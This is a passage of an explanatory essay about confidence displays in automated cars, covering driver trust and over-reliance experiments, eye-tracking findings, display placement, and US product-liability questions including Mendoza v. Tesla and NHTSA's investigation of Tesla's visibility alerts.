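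In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts varied how accurately a display reported the system's confidence to 20 drivers in a simulator. When the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability, the drivers made more correct decisions about whether to take over and trusted the system more. This suggests that they used the display, since its accuracy should have made no difference if they had ignored it and judged the road for themselves. Twenty drivers are too few to estimate how often a wrong confidence value would lead to a wrong decision on the road.

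People are much less forgiving of a mistake they can see. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people short videos of an automated car that explained its actions. The driving was identical and correct each time, but the explanation varied. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, it might give the right explanation, mention a cyclist instead, or say it was merging right because of a cyclist.

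| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the car in this situation | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Comfort with relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

People thought less of the driving when the explanations were wrong, even though the driving itself had not changed. This is the opposite of over-reliance, and it could lead drivers to switch off a system that works. Manchon and colleagues found no such drop in trust, perhaps because their participants saw a few mistakes during a long and mostly good drive. Kaufman's participants, by contrast, saw a wrong explanation in two videos out of three and rated the car after each video.

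A confidence reading is also much harder to check than an explanation. If an explanation labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the driver can see the mistake. But if the display shows 90% confidence and the car gets through the bend, the driver doesn't learn whether 60% would have been more accurate. Drivers may therefore trust a poor confidence display for longer than they would trust a poor explanation.

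### The over-reliance argument step by step

The objection to confidence displays is that drivers stop checking because the displays are usually right, and then miss the case in which the display is wrong. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

On easy roads, a display is usually right when it shows high confidence, but nearly all of its low-confidence warnings may be false. Drivers could therefore learn to believe the high readings and ignore the low ones, which is the worst combination for safety. Most experiments do not reproduce this experience, because they use displays that are always right or sessions with many failures.

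There is reasonable evidence that drivers check less when a system is usually right. The Toronto drivers with the capability display looked at the clues on the road later and for less of the time. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 30 people in a driving simulator. In each trial, the car approached a junction in fog, reported whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or going straight on, and the participant then had about seven seconds to choose. The suggestions were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. People with the more reliable system trusted it more but were less aware of the situation.

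Nearly all of Li's participants were students, and they had to make a decision in every trial, unlike drivers supervising a car for an hour. Checking less is acceptable at Level 3 automation but not at Level 2.

The last step, that drivers then miss the failure, has the least evidence. Lee and Pitts found that mismatched confidence led to fewer correct decisions, which supports it. The late responses in Tijerina's study followed false warnings, so they concern the opposite mistake. In a direct test, people would drive for weeks with a display that was nearly always right. Researchers would then keep the reading high during a real failure and compare these drivers' responses with those of drivers who had no display. None of these experiments did this, and most exposed people to the display for less than an hour.

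### Drivers over-rely without a display too

The comparison with drivers who have no display matters because those drivers are not reliably attentive either. The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* describes a study of 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 car. Those whose introduction to the system stressed its abilities were more likely than the others to take five seconds or more to respond when it unexpectedly disengaged. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds. Many of the differences in understanding between the groups remained after they drove the car, and some grew.

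A display can therefore make drivers less watchful and still prevent more crashes than it causes. Suppose it warns of a share *s* of failures, and drivers respond in time to a share *a* of those. They respond to a share *b* of the failures that come without a warning. Drivers who have no display respond in time to a share *c* of all failures. The display improves the overall result if

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b* > *c*

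Suppose drivers without a display catch 70% of failures, and drivers who get a warning catch 95%. If the display warns of 47% of failures, the share the lane display detected in Yang's study, drivers will catch more failures with it than without it as long as they still catch at least 48% of the failures it misses. If it warns of 79% of failures, as Honda's did with degraded lanes, drivers would catch 75% of all failures even if they never responded without a warning.

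The 70% and 95% are invented, and many false warnings would reduce the second figure, but the calculation shows that over-reliance is much more dangerous with a display that misses many failures than with one that misses few. In the example with 47%, if watchfulness fell to 48%, the display would have given no warning in over nine in ten of the failures that drivers did not catch. A manufacturer could therefore reduce total crashes and still face a series of cases in which its display was reassuring just before the impact.

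### Showing the hazard as well

The traffic map in the Toronto experiment was meant to keep drivers thinking about the road. It stayed on the windscreen throughout the drive, showing the vehicles involved in a possible conflict and where they might go. Drivers could see from it that a car was about to get stuck behind a truck, while the green bars showed only how hard the vehicle directly ahead could brake. Drivers with the map were much more likely to anticipate a hazard than those with only the bars and takeover requests, and they looked at the word task less once the first clue appeared.

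Drivers' trust was still higher with the map than with the basic display, so the map did not work simply by making them distrust the car. He and colleagues think it helped drivers understand the traffic better and so rely on the automation more appropriately. Experienced drivers benefited most in the gap they kept, perhaps because they could interpret the map faster.

The head-up displays in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) are meant to help a driver stay aware of the road during a non-driving task.

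The simulator supplied the Toronto map with the exact position and speed of every vehicle. A real car would need to get much of this from other vehicles and roadside equipment. A map that relied on the car's own sensors would have the same blind spots as the confidence bar. Manufacturers would also have to persuade customers to accept the busier display, because the Toronto drivers found the automation more satisfying with the capability display alone, which made them least likely to anticipate a hazard.

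## Whether the display draws attention from the road

A driver cannot watch the road closely while reading a confidence bar. But a bar that drops in fog also gives a driver who is looking at a phone or a film a reason to look up, so it may increase attention to the road overall. Drivers sometimes look straight at a hazard and still leave the car to deal with it, so a display could improve where they look without preventing a crash.

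### How researchers measure gaze

Eye trackers are cameras, worn as glasses or mounted in the car, that record where a driver is looking many times a second. Researchers divide the view into areas such as the road, the mirrors and the instrument panel. A glance lasts from the moment the eyes enter an area until they leave it. Two common measures are:

monitoring frequency = number of glances at driving-related areas / time

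monitoring ratio = total time spent looking at those areas / time

Measures of drivers' visual attention depend on which areas count as driving-related. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) counted its confidence display, along with the road and the instruments. By that definition, a driver who stared at the display would score as well as one who watched the road. The paper also reported each area separately, which avoids this problem.

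The proportion of time a driver spends looking away does not show how long each glance lasted. A driver who looks away for 10% of a minute may have taken six one-second glances or a single six-second glance. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 30 metres during each short glance and more than 180 metres during the long one. Researchers therefore often report the share of glances longer than two seconds, which earlier studies linked to a higher risk of crashing.

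### What the glance-time guidance covers

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published voluntary guidelines in 2013 for tasks on built-in screens, such as entering a destination. A task should require no more than 12 seconds of looking away from the road in total. The average glance should last no more than two seconds, and at most 15% of glances should last longer than two seconds.

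The regulator wrote these limits for people steering the car themselves, and they fit a confidence display badly. Entering a destination is a task that ends, but a driver may keep checking a confidence bar for the whole journey, so it is unclear what the 12-second limit would apply to. The two-second limit makes little sense at Level 3 but is more useful at Level 2.

A driver can stay within the limit on the share of long glances and still take some very long ones. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues asked 30 Volvo employees to supervise a car that drove itself around a test track for half an hour. For the median driver, 11% of glances away from the car's path lasted more than two seconds, which is within the 15% allowed. Yet 11 of the 30 looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at least once, and one looked at the middle of the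 steering wheel for nearly 40 seconds.

### A heartbeat that followed the fog

Kunze and colleagues tested a confidence display in a simulated Level 3 car. Thirty-four people rode along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while doing a visual search task on a tablet fixed to the centre console. Fog cut visibility from about a kilometre to 90 metres at its thickest. One group had an animated heart in the instrument cluster, with its rate shown as a number. The heart beat 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose. Near the end, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle, while another car was passing on the right.

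The researchers compared where drivers looked during 40 seconds of clear road and during the next 40 seconds, in thick fog. Among drivers with the heartbeat display, the share of time spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points in the fog, and the share spent on the search task fell by the same amount. Drivers without the display did not significantly change where they looked.

Drivers with the display also took over more safely. Their shortest time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it, and they swerved less sharply. They did not take over significantly sooner. They were probably safer because they knew more about what was around them, since they had answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the researchers froze the simulation halfway through.

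Drivers with the heartbeat display spent 12% of their time looking at it in the period before the takeover request. They reported more effort than the other group and solved fewer search tasks, even in clear air, when there was no uncertainty to show. In interviews, they particularly disliked having to keep checking the display. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep up this effort over longer use, and cite earlier work in which people who monitored an uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it.

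Some of this distraction comes with any display that drivers have to check. If a driver looks at it for *g* seconds once every *T* seconds, the display takes up *g* / *T* of their time, and a drop in confidence may go unnoticed for almost *T* seconds. With one-second glances, noticing every drop within ten seconds takes 10% of the driver's time, and noticing it within five seconds takes 20%. The red flash should have made regular checks unnecessary, but a driver searching a tablet can easily miss half a second of red in the instrument cluster.

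The display in this experiment was always right, and fog was the only source of trouble, so drivers who looked up when the heart on the display beat faster always had a good reason to.

### Confidence bars beside a video

A larger experiment placed the confidence display right next to what the drivers were watching. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber and colleagues showed 215 people a filmed drive of about 14 minutes through city streets, a highway and suburbs, in a simulator of a Level 3 car. A simulated head-up display, which overlays images on the driver's view of the road, played one-minute documentaries.

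The researchers added road signs marked with a white cross to the film to give participants a reason to watch the road as well. Participants had to press a button when they noticed one. They knew they would also have to answer questions about the documentaries, but the signs had priority.

One group saw only the video. A second group also saw wing-shaped bars beside it, which grew and changed from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose. A third group saw a message to check the environment in place of the picture whenever uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. The fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions. The uncertainty level was based on moment-by-moment ratings of the film by 18 experts, so it did not contain the errors of a real car's estimate.

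The gaze results cover the 209 people with usable recordings:

| Average time looking at the video display | Video only | Bars | Interruptions | Bars and interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole drive | 473 s | 512 s | 376 s | 355 s |
| Only while the picture was playing in all groups | 430 s | 465 s | 352 s | 332 s |

People with the bars looked at the video for 39 seconds longer than people with the video alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Viewing times varied widely, from ten seconds to 12 minutes in the video-only group, and the data are compatible with anything from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more with the bars. Gerber and colleagues still describe the effect of the bars alone as negative, based on animated heatmaps of where each group was looking at each moment. In these, the group with the bars stayed on the video longer and looked at other road users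 later. Near the end, this group was clearly late in looking at a pedestrian who seemed about to step into the road.

The heatmaps are weaker evidence than the totals because one researcher picked out the differences by watching them repeatedly in slow motion and consulting the team. The finding about the pedestrian also comes from a single event. It is fair to conclude that the bars did not make people watch the road more, which was their purpose, and may have made them watch it less.

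Gerber and colleagues suggest that the bars left drivers to decide whether to stop watching something entertaining, and that many kept watching. Alternatively, drivers may have taken a green bar as permission to continue, much as Helldin's drivers looked away more when they could see how well the system was coping. The study did not test either explanation directly.

The interruptions had a clearer effect, reducing the time spent on the video by 97 seconds. Of those, 78 seconds came from periods when the picture was available to everyone, so the missing picture explains only a small part of the drop. After an interruption, people kept glancing at the road in a regular rhythm, which the researchers call an echo. The echoes looked stronger and the responses faster in the group with both designs, perhaps because people could see from the bars that an interruption was coming. But total viewing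 time differed by only 22 seconds between the two interrupted groups, which could easily be due to chance.

The interruptions did not significantly change how usable people found the system or how well they remembered the documentaries. All four groups noticed the added signs about equally often and equally fast. Although the signs were there mainly to compete for attention, this result is a reason not to treat less time watching the video as proof of better awareness. Nobody had to take over the car, so the experiment cannot show whether the interrupted drivers would have been safer.

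### Screens that show other information

Gonçalves, Louw and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of information from dash-based human-machine interfaces on drivers’ gaze patterns*, studied lane changes after a simulated Level 3 car handed back control. When the instrument panel showed helpful information, drivers looked at it longer, and at the road less, just before they decided what to do. The panel did not show the system's confidence, but drivers would most want to know how well the system is working at the moment of decision, when they should be watching the road.

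Looking at a display for longer can help drivers take over if the information is good enough. In *Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers' takeover performance*, Shi, Chai and colleagues (2024) compared plain takeover requests with requests that also showed which neighbouring lane was safe. The more informative requests took up 5.7% of drivers' gaze over the next seven seconds, compared with 2.7% for the plain ones, but led to smoother takeovers. Drivers who received them also looked at their mirrors about half as much. This was harmless in the experiment, where the lane information was always correct. If it had been wrong, these drivers would have been less likely to notice a car coming up beside them.

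*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) used a display that came closer to showing the system's confidence. A tablet in a Level 3 simulator showed a rating of the car's perception of its surroundings as excellent, medium or poor. It also showed the type of road, the speed limit, upcoming events and whether automated driving was available. The 34 participants had no other task.

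The share of time drivers spent looking at the tablet was roughly 1.6 times as high in automated as in manual driving. Their gaze at the road did not differ significantly, but they looked at the speedometer only about a third as much. Some of the extra time on the tablet may therefore have come from the speedometer, which they no longer needed. Cai and colleagues treated the tablet as a single area and had no group without the perception rating, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of that rating in particular.

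### Which driver the display is distracting

Whether a confidence display makes drivers neglect the road depends on what they would otherwise be doing. In Kunze's experiment, drivers paid more attention to the road and less to the search task. Drivers at Level 3 are allowed to do such tasks, and the display helped them stop the task at the right time. Gerber's video-only group spent more than half of the drive looking at the video, so any harm from the bars was in addition to the considerable inattention already permitted.

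For an attentive Level 2 driver, glances at the display may replace glances at the road rather than at a film. Suppose such a driver watches the road 80% of the time and begins to spend 10% of the time checking a confidence bar. If those glances all replace glances at the road, that 80% falls to 70%. On an easy road, the bar hardly ever changes, so the driver learns almost nothing from checking it. Another lane-change experiment by Gonçalves's group gives some reason for concern, since drivers' gaze was more scattered in partial automation. The researchers attribute this to heavier reliance on a screen in the centre console.

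Many Level 2 drivers are not that attentive, though. The Volvo employees who looked away for eight seconds or more had no confidence display, and the researchers had forbidden them to use their phones. The benefit of a warning that made such a driver look up before a difficult stretch could outweigh the distraction of many short glances at a screen. But the display could equally encourage drivers to look away for longer while it showed high confidence, as the Toronto experiment with the capability bars suggests.

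The objection that the display draws attention from the road is plausible for a driver who is properly supervising a Level 2 car, but neither Kunze nor Gerber tested a Level 2 car, so their results cannot confirm it. For a Level 3 driver who is busy with something else, the heartbeat experiment is evidence against the objection, and the results for the bars are inconclusive.

### Drivers who look but do not act

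Even perfect attention to the road would not guarantee safety. After their first test-track experiment, in which the car braked by itself, Victor and colleagues ran two more in which it did not. The 76 drivers got a reminder whenever they looked away for too long. After the drivers had followed another car for half an hour, it suddenly swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead.

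Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. The reminders got drivers to watch the road far more than in the first experiment, and the researchers report that those who crashed had their eyes on the object. Six of the 16 who crashed in the last experiment did look away from the path briefly during the final five seconds, but the five who crashed in the experiment before it kept their eyes on the path throughout those seconds.

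Warnings about the system's limits did not solve the problem either. The 60 drivers in the last experiment had all learned in training that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer, but 16 of them crashed. Half of the 60 also got reminders to hold the steering wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, and seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel shortly before.

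Most of the drivers who crashed in the last experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Across both experiments, those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 among the others. One explained that the car had driven steadily and "did not feel like it was unsure". Half an hour of smooth driving had made the system seem confident to this driver, even without a display.

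The test track may have made participants more passive than they would be in traffic. They all worked for Volvo, had test leaders in the car and could see that the inflatable car was not real. Some who hit the rubbish bag in the second experiment said afterwards that hitting it was probably not dangerous in a controlled test. However, a simulator experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, had similar results. Automation had little consistent effect on how soon drivers looked at developing hazards, but those in the Level 2 car acted later and left themselves less time before a collision.

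A low confidence reading might have made it clear to the Volvo drivers, as their training had not, that the car would not brake for this object. But a real car could give that warning only if it detected that something was wrong. If it failed to detect the bag, its confidence would stay high, and a driver who already expected it to brake would have one more reason to wait. Tests of confidence displays therefore need to record not only where drivers look but also whether and when they brake or steer, as Kunze's did.

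### Moving the signal out of the driver's way

Designers can try to reduce the glances a display needs by moving it closer to the driver's view of the road. Shi and colleagues compared three positions for a takeover request: the instrument panel, a head-up display and strips of LEDs around the edge of the driver's view. The 30 participants, all students, were playing Tetris on a phone when the request came, with a broken-down vehicle seven seconds ahead.

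| | Instrument panel | Head-up display | LED strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | 2.69 s | 2.67 s | 2.45 s |
| Gaze at the takeover request | 4.8% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Gaze at the broken-down vehicle | 22% | 17% | 20% |
| Gaze at the rest of the road | 64% | 64% | 68% |

Drivers took over no faster with the head-up display than with the instrument panel. With the head-up display, they looked longer at the takeover request and less at the broken-down vehicle, even though both were in front of them. Shi and colleagues describe the risk as an "attention tunnel", in which the projected image holds the driver's attention although the eyes are pointing at the road. Projecting images over the road also makes gaze harder to measure. In Gerber's simulator, the video and the road were on the same projection screen, so the eye tracker could not distinguish people watching the video from people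 looking through it at the road.

Drivers hardly looked at the LED strips. They took over about a quarter of a second sooner, but only when the strips also showed which lane was safe. People see little detail at the edge of their vision but notice movement there well, so a strip can signal that confidence has dropped more easily than it can explain why. The result supports the position of the strips but does not prove that they would work for a graded confidence estimate, because all the requests also came with a beep, and a takeover request has a clearer meaning than a fall from high to medium confidence.

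Kunze's thesis similarly concludes from the heartbeat experiment that a visual display reduces the benefits of communicating uncertainty, which led to the peripheral display. Vibration can communicate uncertainty without requiring drivers to look at a display. *Feeling Uncertain*, for example, is a study of a vibrating belt that communicates the uncertainty of the car's sensors. Drivers who feel such a signal still have to look at the road to find out what is wrong.

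Interrupting the video goes further than moving the signal, because the driver no longer decides when to look up. Of the designs that respond to confidence while a driver is watching something, it has the best gaze results, and people in Gerber's experiment tolerated it. It works only on screens that the car controls, so it would not stop a film on a phone. It also depends on the same confidence estimate as the bar. If the estimate stays high while the car is losing the lane, the video keeps playing. If it often falls for no reason, the interruptions will make the video very hard to follow. People kept checking the road between interruptions, which offers some protection when the estimate is wrongly high.

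At Level 2, where the driver should not be watching a film, the nearest equivalent is the attention reminder. In the second Volvo experiment, a message appeared when the driver had looked away for 3.4 seconds, and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Because the reminder is triggered by where the driver looks, it works even when the car is wrongly confident. A manufacturer could also shorten the delay when confidence falls, so that a driver entering fog would get the message after two seconds instead of 3.4, without having to read a confidence bar.

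## The manufacturer's liability when the display is wrong

Suppose a Level 2 car that allows hands-off driving enters fog on a motorway at 110 km/h. The display shows high confidence (90%), so the driver keeps their hands off the wheel and watches the road less closely than the fog requires. The car does not detect a truck stopped ahead in its lane and hits it, injuring both the driver and someone in the truck.

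No court appears to have decided a case about a confidence display, probably because production cars such as Tesla's and Mercedes-Benz's have shown drivers icons and warnings instead of a graded estimate of the system's confidence. Lawyers for the driver in the fog would have to rely on general product liability law and on cases about other things carmakers have told their customers.

### Four claims the driver could bring in the United States

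Product liability in the US is mostly state law, so the exact tests vary. The driver could bring several claims at once.

A design-defect claim concerns how the company designed the car and its display. Courts use two main tests. Under one, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a way the company could foresee. Under the other, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Many states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

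One alternative design in this case would keep the display from rising above medium when something reduces the camera's view, which Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot already detects. The carmaker would reply that the display would then show medium on thousands of foggy drives that the car handles well, and that drivers would learn to ignore it. Suppose the change costs $2 million and prevents two crashes, and that each crash does $5 million of harm. The change is still worth making if ignored warnings lead to one additional crash, but not if they lead to two. Both sides would need evidence about how drivers respond to false warnings, and experiments so far provide little evidence about long-term use.

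For a failure-to-warn claim, the driver would have to show that the company knew or should have known that the display could read too high in fog, and that an ordinary driver would not realise this. They would also have to show that the company did not warn drivers adequately and that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. If the company's own tests had shown readings 40 points too high in fog, a sentence in the manual calling the display "approximate" would probably not be an adequate warning. But a driver who never opened the manual could hardly argue that better wording in it would have prevented the harm, so they would have to argue that the warning should have been on the screen.

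To prove fraudulent misrepresentation, the driver must show that the company made a false statement, knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and intended people to act on it. The driver must also have suffered harm by reasonably relying on the statement. For negligent misrepresentation, the driver does not have to prove that the company knew or did not care, only that it had no reasonable grounds for believing the statement. Some states also hold a seller responsible, even without fault, for misstating an important fact about a product to the public. A single bad reading would be poor evidence of fraud, because the software presumably displayed what it had calculated. The case would be much stronger if engineers had reported the problem with fog and managers had released the display anyway.

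The last claim, breach of an express warranty, comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted in some form. A seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller does not have to use the word "warranty", but general praise does not count. A reading that appears three years after the purchase fits this test poorly, because it can hardly have persuaded the driver to buy the car. An advertisement promising that the car "always tells you when it is unsure" would fit much better.

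The person in the truck could bring the design-defect claim as easily as the driver, but would have more difficulty with misrepresentation and warranty claims because they never saw the display or bought the car.

### Mendoza v. Tesla

*Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes a California case that began with a similar crash. Genesis Mendoza Martinez was driving a 2014 Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged at about 4 a.m. one day in February 2023. The car hit a fire truck at roughly 70 mph while the truck was parked across the lanes at the scene of an earlier accident. Mendoza died and his brother was seriously injured. The lawsuit alleged that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, which led Mendoza to trust it too much.

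In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), Tesla asked the federal District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss the claims before trial, but Judge Vince Chhabria allowed the misrepresentation claims to continue. He found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", especially given the allegations that Tesla employees had been concerned about it and that German regulators had asked for a different one. At this stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Chhabria did not decide whether the name had actually misled Mendoza.

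Chhabria ruled that statements by Musk, including one from 2016 that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver, could also support a claim. Mendoza's car was older than the statements, but Tesla could update its software remotely. However, the name "Autopilot" was the only statement the plaintiffs had specified that Mendoza relied on. To use the others at trial, they would have needed evidence that he relied on those in particular.

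Chhabria also dismissed the plaintiffs' claim that Tesla had concealed important facts, because they had not adequately alleged that it had a duty to disclose them. He explained that a half-truth, such as a technically true but misleading answer to a question, can create that duty, but the plaintiffs had argued that the name was simply a lie. He allowed them to try again with more facts.

A confidence reading could be a better example of a half-truth than the name "Autopilot". A reading of 90% may correctly summarise the scores of the objects the car has detected, but the driver will misunderstand it if nobody has told them that a missed truck has no score and so cannot lower the number. Lawyers could use Chhabria's reasoning to argue that the company should have explained this, although his order concerned only one name and a few public statements and does not bind other courts.

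Lambert reported on 2 September 2026 that Tesla had settled the case on confidential terms. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the statements were false, whether Mendoza relied on them or whether they caused his death.

### The driver's argument in five premises

The fullest version of the driver's case has five premises:

1. The reading was a statement by the manufacturer.
2. It was wrong for this situation.
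3. The driver relied on it.
4. The reliance was foreseeable and reasonable.
5. It caused the crash.

If the manufacturer defeats any one of these elements, the misrepresentation claim will usually fail. A design-defect claim is harder to defeat this way. A faulty confidence display, like a faulty fuel gauge, can make a car defective whether or not its reading counts as a statement by the company.

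On the first premise, the manufacturer's best defence is that nobody at the company said anything about this stretch of road. Software estimated what would happen next, and the law generally treats estimates and predictions as opinions, which cannot be false in the way that a fact can. The driver would answer that people at the company chose the wording, colours and thresholds to inform drivers. Chhabria's order also helps the driver. He noted that a prediction can support a fraud claim if the speaker claims special expertise and the listener may reasonably rely on it, and a manufacturer knows far more about its car's cameras than a driver in fog does.

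### Whether one crash proves a 90% reading wrong

The manufacturer has a stronger defence on the second premise. If the car copes with 90% of the situations in which it displays 90%, it fails in one out of ten. The crash may have been one of those failures, in which case the display was accurate.

A single failure is still some evidence against the display. Suppose the car copes with such fog either 90% of the time, as displayed, or only half the time. A failure is five times as likely if the display is wrong (50% instead of 10%). Someone who initially thought the odds were 20 to 1 that the display was accurate should lower them to 4 to 1 after the crash, and would still think it was probably right.

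Records from many cars could settle the question. Suppose the manufacturer's logs contain 400 separate occasions when its cars displayed 90% confidence in fog. If the display were accurate, the system would have failed on about 40 of them, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 12. If the logs show 120 failures, the display was reading far too high in fog. The driver's lawyers should ask for the fog records specifically, because a display can be well calibrated over all driving and still be badly wrong in fog.

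The manufacturer must also explain what the 90% refers to. It could be the chance that a detected object has the right label, or that the car will keep its lane for the next ten seconds. If it is the chance of getting through the next kilometre without a failure, a car with that chance on every kilometre has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of driving 100 km without failing. By defending its display this way, the company would admit that the car was unfit for hands-off driving in fog, which would help the driver prove a design defect.

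A bar labeled "high" avoids the arithmetic of a numerical display, but jurors must then decide what "high confidence" means. They may well decide it means the car can detect a stopped truck.

### Reliance and causation

The manufacturer could argue that this driver would have kept their hands off the wheel whatever the display showed. Experiments with Level 2 cars found that many drivers neglect the road even without such a display. The behavior of the Toronto drivers who waited for a takeover request is evidence that people can come to depend on a display, but not evidence of what this driver was thinking in the fog.

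The car's log could show the reading in the last minute before the crash, and a cabin camera might show whether the driver looked at it. These records would be more precise evidence of reliance than Mendoza's family had for Musk's statements from years earlier. They could also defeat the driver's claim. If the camera shows the driver looking at a phone for 30 seconds and never glancing at the display, the driver cannot have relied on that reading. They might still have relied on the display to alert them if anything went wrong, but that is harder to prove.

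Foreseeable reliance is fairly easy to establish, because a manufacturer shows drivers a confidence reading so that they will use it. Manufacturers also have notice from published experiments that some drivers will rely on it too much. The manufacturer can still argue that the reliance was unreasonable, because the driver of a Level 2 car had agreed to watch the road, could see the fog and may have known that cameras work badly in it. The driver's best reply is that a reading meant to show how well the car is coping is most useful when conditions look bad, and it cannot help in fog if drivers must ignore every high reading there.

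A misrepresentation claim requires the driver's reliance on the display to have been reasonable, but a design-defect claim can cover careless behaviour that the company should have expected. The driver's carelessness can then reduce the compensation instead of ending the claim.

On the last premise, the manufacturer would argue that the crash happened because the car missed the truck, and that a correct reading would not have saved anyone. The distances make this a serious defence. Suppose the driver can see 90 metres through the fog, takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The distance needed to stop is

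*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. At 110 km/h, the result is about 97 metres. Even a driver who was watching the road and braked as soon as the truck appeared would hit it, at about 36 km/h.

At 80 km/h, however, the stopping distance is only about 58 metres. The driver could therefore argue that a low reading well before the truck appeared would have made them slow down and then stop in time. This argument depends on when the reading should have dropped. A drop two seconds before the crash would have been correct but too late to help, while a drop a minute earlier could have prevented the collision.

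The driver does not have to prove that the display was the only cause. The missed truck, the false reassurance and the driver's inattention can all be causes of the same crash.

### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

A manufacturer could tell drivers that the display may be wrong and that they must always watch the road. A clear disclaimer makes reliance on the display less reasonable and helps the manufacturer show that it gave adequate warning. It can also explain what the reading means, for example that it covers only the objects the car has detected, not those it has missed. This explanation is more useful to both sides than a general statement that no system is perfect.

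A warning not to rely on the display is unlikely to protect a company whose display encourages drivers to do so. If the screen shows a large green "high confidence", a jury may give it more weight than a warning on page 240 of the manual never to rely on it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller generally cannot use a disclaimer to cancel an express warranty. The Code also presumes that a contract term limiting damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair, and the person in the truck never accepted any terms.

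A warning does not necessarily excuse a design that the company could have made safer. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a Florida case, Benavides v. Tesla, in which the instructions warned drivers not to use Autopilot on the kind of road where the crash happened. The court still let a jury consider whether Tesla should have prevented drivers from switching it on there.

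The last Volvo experiment also gives reason to doubt general warnings, because some drivers crashed despite being trained on the car's limits. In the Mendoza case, Tesla argued that the driver had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. Tesla settled before a jury could consider that defence.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility alerts

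The closest real case to the driver in the fog is a US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, which relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when conditions such as glare or fog were degrading the system's performance and to alert the driver. The alert is only a status display, but if it fails to appear, the driver gets the same false reassurance as from a confidence bar that stays high.

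NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, and the agency usually completes it within 18 months.

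NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this stage of the investigation, describes the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". NHTSA listed nine crashes, one fatal, and planned to examine six more incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the collision. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, in which the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

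The victim of the fatal crash was Johna Story, 71, who had got out of her car on an Arizona highway in November 2023 to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun glare. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported in July that the case had settled on undisclosed terms. The case therefore ended without a verdict, which might have addressed whether a carmaker is responsible for a missing visibility alert.

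Tesla began developing an update to the alert software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported this crash to NHTSA. Tesla analysed the nine crashes and found that the update might have affected three of them. This illustrates the problem of causation, because even in those three, an earlier alert might not have made the driver brake in time. In the other six, Tesla could argue that better detection of poor visibility would have changed nothing, while a plaintiff could argue that the update was still not good enough. NHTSA also has concerns about the updated software, and in March it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

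### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were limiting the system's ability to detect hazards, or that they were responsible for intervening. Several of the requests would be just as useful to someone suing over a confidence display.

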